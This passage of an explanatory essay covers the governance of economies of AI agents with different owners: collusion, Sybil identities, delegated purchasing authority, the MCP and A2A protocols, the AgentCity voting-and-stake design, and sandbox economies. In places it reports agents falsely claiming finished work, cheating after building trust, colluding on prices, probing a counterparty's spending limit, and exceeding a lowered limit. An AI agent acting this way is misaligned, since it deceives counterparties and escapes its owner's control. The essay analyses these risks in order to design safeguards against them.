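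The owners may also want different things. A sales agent could falsely claim to have finished a job, or build trust through small deals and then cheat on a large one. Collusion is harder to control than most failures because the companies whose agents collude make money from it. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but the case suggests that someone other than the sellers has to watch the market.

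Agents with different owners can cause failures even when no owner has bad intentions. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer at once, that insurer may raise its price, and the agents then all switch to the next cheapest. Each insurer sees only its own customers come and go. A platform could detect the pattern and require a delay between an agent's decision and the switch.

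In open environments, an agent may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. One owner can recommend itself under many identities, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. Agents are also easily persuaded. In one set of experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive adversary to a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

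A company can give its outward-facing agent very little power, for example by letting it extract data from documents but not make payments. This suits simple, repetitive work. An agent that has to find new suppliers and negotiate with them needs more freedom, so its owner has to rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance and say most of its infrastructure is still immature.

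### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the software company's purchasing agent wants to buy test servers from a supplier's sales agent. The purchasing agent must first prove its identity, so it presents a credential signed by the software company, and the supplier's software checks the signature. But anyone can create a key and claim it belongs to the software company. In a marketplace, the operator can confirm whose key it is. In an open environment, the supplier needs a credential issuer it trusts, and Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer for agents.

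The credential must also be traceable to somebody responsible. Bucci and Lu write in their draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation that an identity naming only the acting agent is insufficient when a person or institution must be held accountable.

The supplier next needs proof of delegated power, since a genuine employee of a company may still have no right to buy anything. The software company could sign a statement that this agent may order server hardware until the end of the month. If the order came through the coordinator, each handover would add a signed statement, and the supplier could check that none of them expanded the power originally granted. The wording can still be ambiguous, since "server hardware" might or might not include a three-year maintenance contract. Bucci and Lu point out that a human delegate might ask about an unclear limit, whereas an automated one acts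 as far as its rules permit.

The supplier wants to know that the order is within the software company's spending limit, but if it learns that the company can spend $20,000, it has less reason to accept $12,000. The supplier could instead ask the company's governance layer whether the final offer is within the limit and receive only a yes or no. The layer should answer only once per signed offer, or the sales agent could find the limit by asking about one price after another.

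Information about an agent's authority also has to be current. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, several days earlier, and closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again just before ordering would have prevented this, but it would not stop the agent from placing two $8,000 orders with different suppliers under a $10,000 limit, because neither supplier knows about the other's order. Only the buyer or its payment provider can reserve the money for the first order and refuse the second.

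Before the deal becomes binding, both agents should send a structured statement of the price, quantity and delivery terms. If the statements differ, the deal stops. If they match, both companies sign and keep them, along with records of their own agents' actions. Signed records can still contradict each other. If the supplier says it delivered ten servers and the buyer says it received eight, the companies may need a third record, such as the courier's.

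How a dispute is resolved depends on the tier. Within one company, a manager can reverse the transaction. A marketplace can hold the payment during a cooling-off period, or name an arbitrator and decide in advance what counts as evidence. In an open environment, the buyer may have to go to court and may not be able to find out whom to sue. In many legal systems, a company is bound by its representative's deal if the company gave the other side good reason to believe the representative had authority. Nobody has fully worked out how such principles apply to AI agents.

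### What MCP and A2A carry

Two protocols handle much of the communication between agents and other software. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different developers could find each other and exchange tasks.

The November 2025 version of MCP has optional access control for remote servers. It uses OAuth, the standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives a token that works only for one named server, and that server must not pass the token to another service. In A2A, each agent publishes a card listing its name, skills, address and accepted login methods, and the agent's owner can sign the card.

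Both protocols, as they stood in late 2025, left most of the purchase to the companies:

| Step | What MCP or A2A provides | What the companies must add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Access tokens in MCP, agent cards in A2A | An issuer that both trust |
| Delegated power | Permissions that each server defines for itself | Proof of every handover and agreed meanings |
| Spending limit | No standard field | A check at the moment of the order, and a reservation |
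| Record | Task numbers and messages in A2A | Signed terms and logs that agents cannot alter |
| Dispute | Nothing | A contract, an arbitrator and a way to reverse payment |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, has finished standards that fill part of the gap. A 2020 standard lets a token name both the user and the program acting for the user, and list earlier programs in the chain. However, that list is only informational, and recipients must not use it to decide whether to grant access. A 2023 standard lets a program request permission for a specific payment, including the amount and the recipient. Engineers submitted proposals in 2025 to extend OAuth to AI agents, but these were Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed.

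In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. NIST was seeking comments on a possible project to apply existing standards, and the paper does not itself set a standard.

Bucci and Lu's report, labeled "Pre-Draft", is also at an early stage and sets requirements without choosing a technology. It mainly argues that the critical control is checking authority at the moment of action, because a valid delegation does not prove that an action is still appropriate. If the system cannot complete the check, for example because the network is down, it should refuse the action. In the purchase, the supplier would therefore turn away a legitimate order whenever it could not reach the buyer's governance layer.

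The report also warns against systems that don't let people delegate only part of their authority. People using such systems tend to share their own credentials, so the log no longer shows who acted. A protocol can standardise how two companies exchange credentials, but the companies still have to agree on the obligations that come with them.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the payment. Card networks already have procedures for disputed payments, which probably helps explain why agents could make card purchases before there was a general system for identifying them.

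### AgentCity

*AgentCity* proposes a system of government for agents with different owners. Agents make the operating rules, software carries them out and humans judge violations. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite.

Agents can write rules only about the work itself, such as how to divide a project, how much each part may cost and when it is due. People write the basic rules, which agents cannot change, and also set the voting procedure and the method of calculating reputation. A proposal becomes a contract as follows:

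1. An agent proposes a way to divide the work and finds at least five sponsors.
2. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds, after seeing data on past performance.
3. Each agent ranks all the options. At least 60% must vote, and the option that wins the most one-to-one comparisons is chosen.
4. Software checks the result against the basic rules, including the limits on budgets.
5. A system agent fills in a contract template, and software confirms that the contract matches the proposal.

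Agents then bid for the work. With the default weights, a bid scores 0.6 × reputation × fit with the task + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget). Suppose a task has a budget of $100 and two agents fit it perfectly. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for $90 scores 0.58. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it would have to ask for less than $30 to win. This protects buyers from unknown agents, but it could keep good newcomers out.

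Every agent has a registered human owner, who deposits a stake. If an agent breaks the rules, a panel of at least five people can freeze it and take some or all of the stake. This deters an owner only if

probability of detection × stake × share forfeited > gain from cheating.

If an agent could gain $20,000 by cheating and the system catches half of all cheats, the stake must exceed $40,000 to deter it, even if the owner forfeits the whole stake when the agent is caught. Small companies might not be able to afford this.

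*AgentCity* claims that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners act in good faith, the whole collective will serve human intentions. The April 2026 paper has no results to support this. It reports only a pilot, with five agents and mock contracts, that showed the experiment was feasible. The main experiment, then in progress, would compare four systems of government, ranging from no rules to the full design, with 200 agents each. A second experiment would use up to 1,000 agents.

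Even good results would leave important parts of the claim untested. The experiment simulates the owners and judges, so it cannot show whether real owners would correct their agents after losing money. It compares rules in contracts with rules in prompts, but does not test the same contracts written by people. An advantage for the full design could therefore come from enforcement and payments rather than from letting agents make the rules.

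An owner with many agents could also control a vote, because each agent has one vote, whatever its stake. In a collective of 200, a vote is valid with 120 participants, so an owner with 61 agents could decide it. The software checks for agents with suspiciously similar rankings, but the planned test of this check uses five agents with identical rankings, which *AgentCity* acknowledges is the easiest case to detect. The system records who owns each agent, so it could count votes by owner instead. That would help, although an owner could still register agents through other people.

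The design also depends on four system agents, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and write the contracts. *AgentCity* assumes they are trustworthy and leaves attacks on them to future work. It estimates that, with default settings, its treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the fees or payments to keep it running.

### A border between economies

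*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, focuses more on how closely an economy of agents connects to the human economy than on who governs the agents. It calls an economy of agents a "sandbox economy" and describes how closely it connects to the human economy as the permeability of its border. It expects that, on the current path, a very large agent economy will develop without deliberate design and with a highly permeable border, so a crash in the agent economy could spread to the human one.

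The software company could have a closed economy if its teams bid for time on the test server with tokens that nobody can exchange for money. A bidding war would then waste computing time but no cash. If agents could sell the tokens for dollars, the same bidding war could cost the company money. A regulator or platform could allow limited exchange, such as at most $10,000 a day for each company, which would give people time to intervene before losses grew.

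AgentCity's border is open by design, because real stakes and payments make owners care about their agents' behaviour. Closing the border would remove the danger, but it would also remove this incentive and stop agents from buying a server from an outside supplier. The two proposals are partly complementary, since a collective could use AgentCity's ownership records inside a border that limits how much money crosses each day.

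A limit works only if agents cannot avoid it by trading elsewhere. For example, two agents could settle in tokens inside the market while their owners exchange dollars outside it. *Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes "mission economies", in which markets direct agents towards a common goal. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has deployed mission economies at scale.

### Platforms and the power to settle disputes

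A shared platform reduces the number of agreements its members have to negotiate. Fifty companies would need 1,225 agreements to cover every pair, but only 50 if each signs up with the same platform. The platform can also verify owners, hold payments until delivery and suspend agents that cheat.

The same position gives the platform power over its members. It can raise fees, exclude competitors or change the ranking of offers. If it owns the reputation scores, a seller that leaves has to start again without a reputation. A platform that runs the market and also sells in it can see its rivals' bids, which ordinary participants cannot. Reid and colleagues nonetheless treat a platform's own agents as ordinary participants and leave market failures outside their scope.

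AgentCity would replace the platform's private rules with public ones that members can read. But the people who fund the system still define its purpose, and human principals still set the limits within which agents vote.

Having several competing platforms would make it easier for companies to leave one, but harder to stop a failure that spreads between them. If a popular tool starts sending harmful instructions to agents on five platforms, all five have to block it. Reid and colleagues find that no organisation has brought platform operators together to plan a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

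Dividing the platform's functions among separate bodies seems more promising than having one powerful platform or none. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that let browsers verify websites. A similar body could issue identities to agents, independent arbitrators could settle disputes, and sellers could take their reputation with them to another market. The identity issuer would need funding and wide acceptance, and it would establish only who owns an agent, not whether the owner is honest.

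How much a collective needs a platform also depends on the size of its deals. Two known companies that trade servers worth $500,000 can write their own contract and go to court if it fails. A buyer that loses $50 to an unknown agent will not sue, even if it can find the owner. A platform is therefore most needed for many small purchases between strangers, where its power to refund a payment or suspend a seller may be the only practical remedy.
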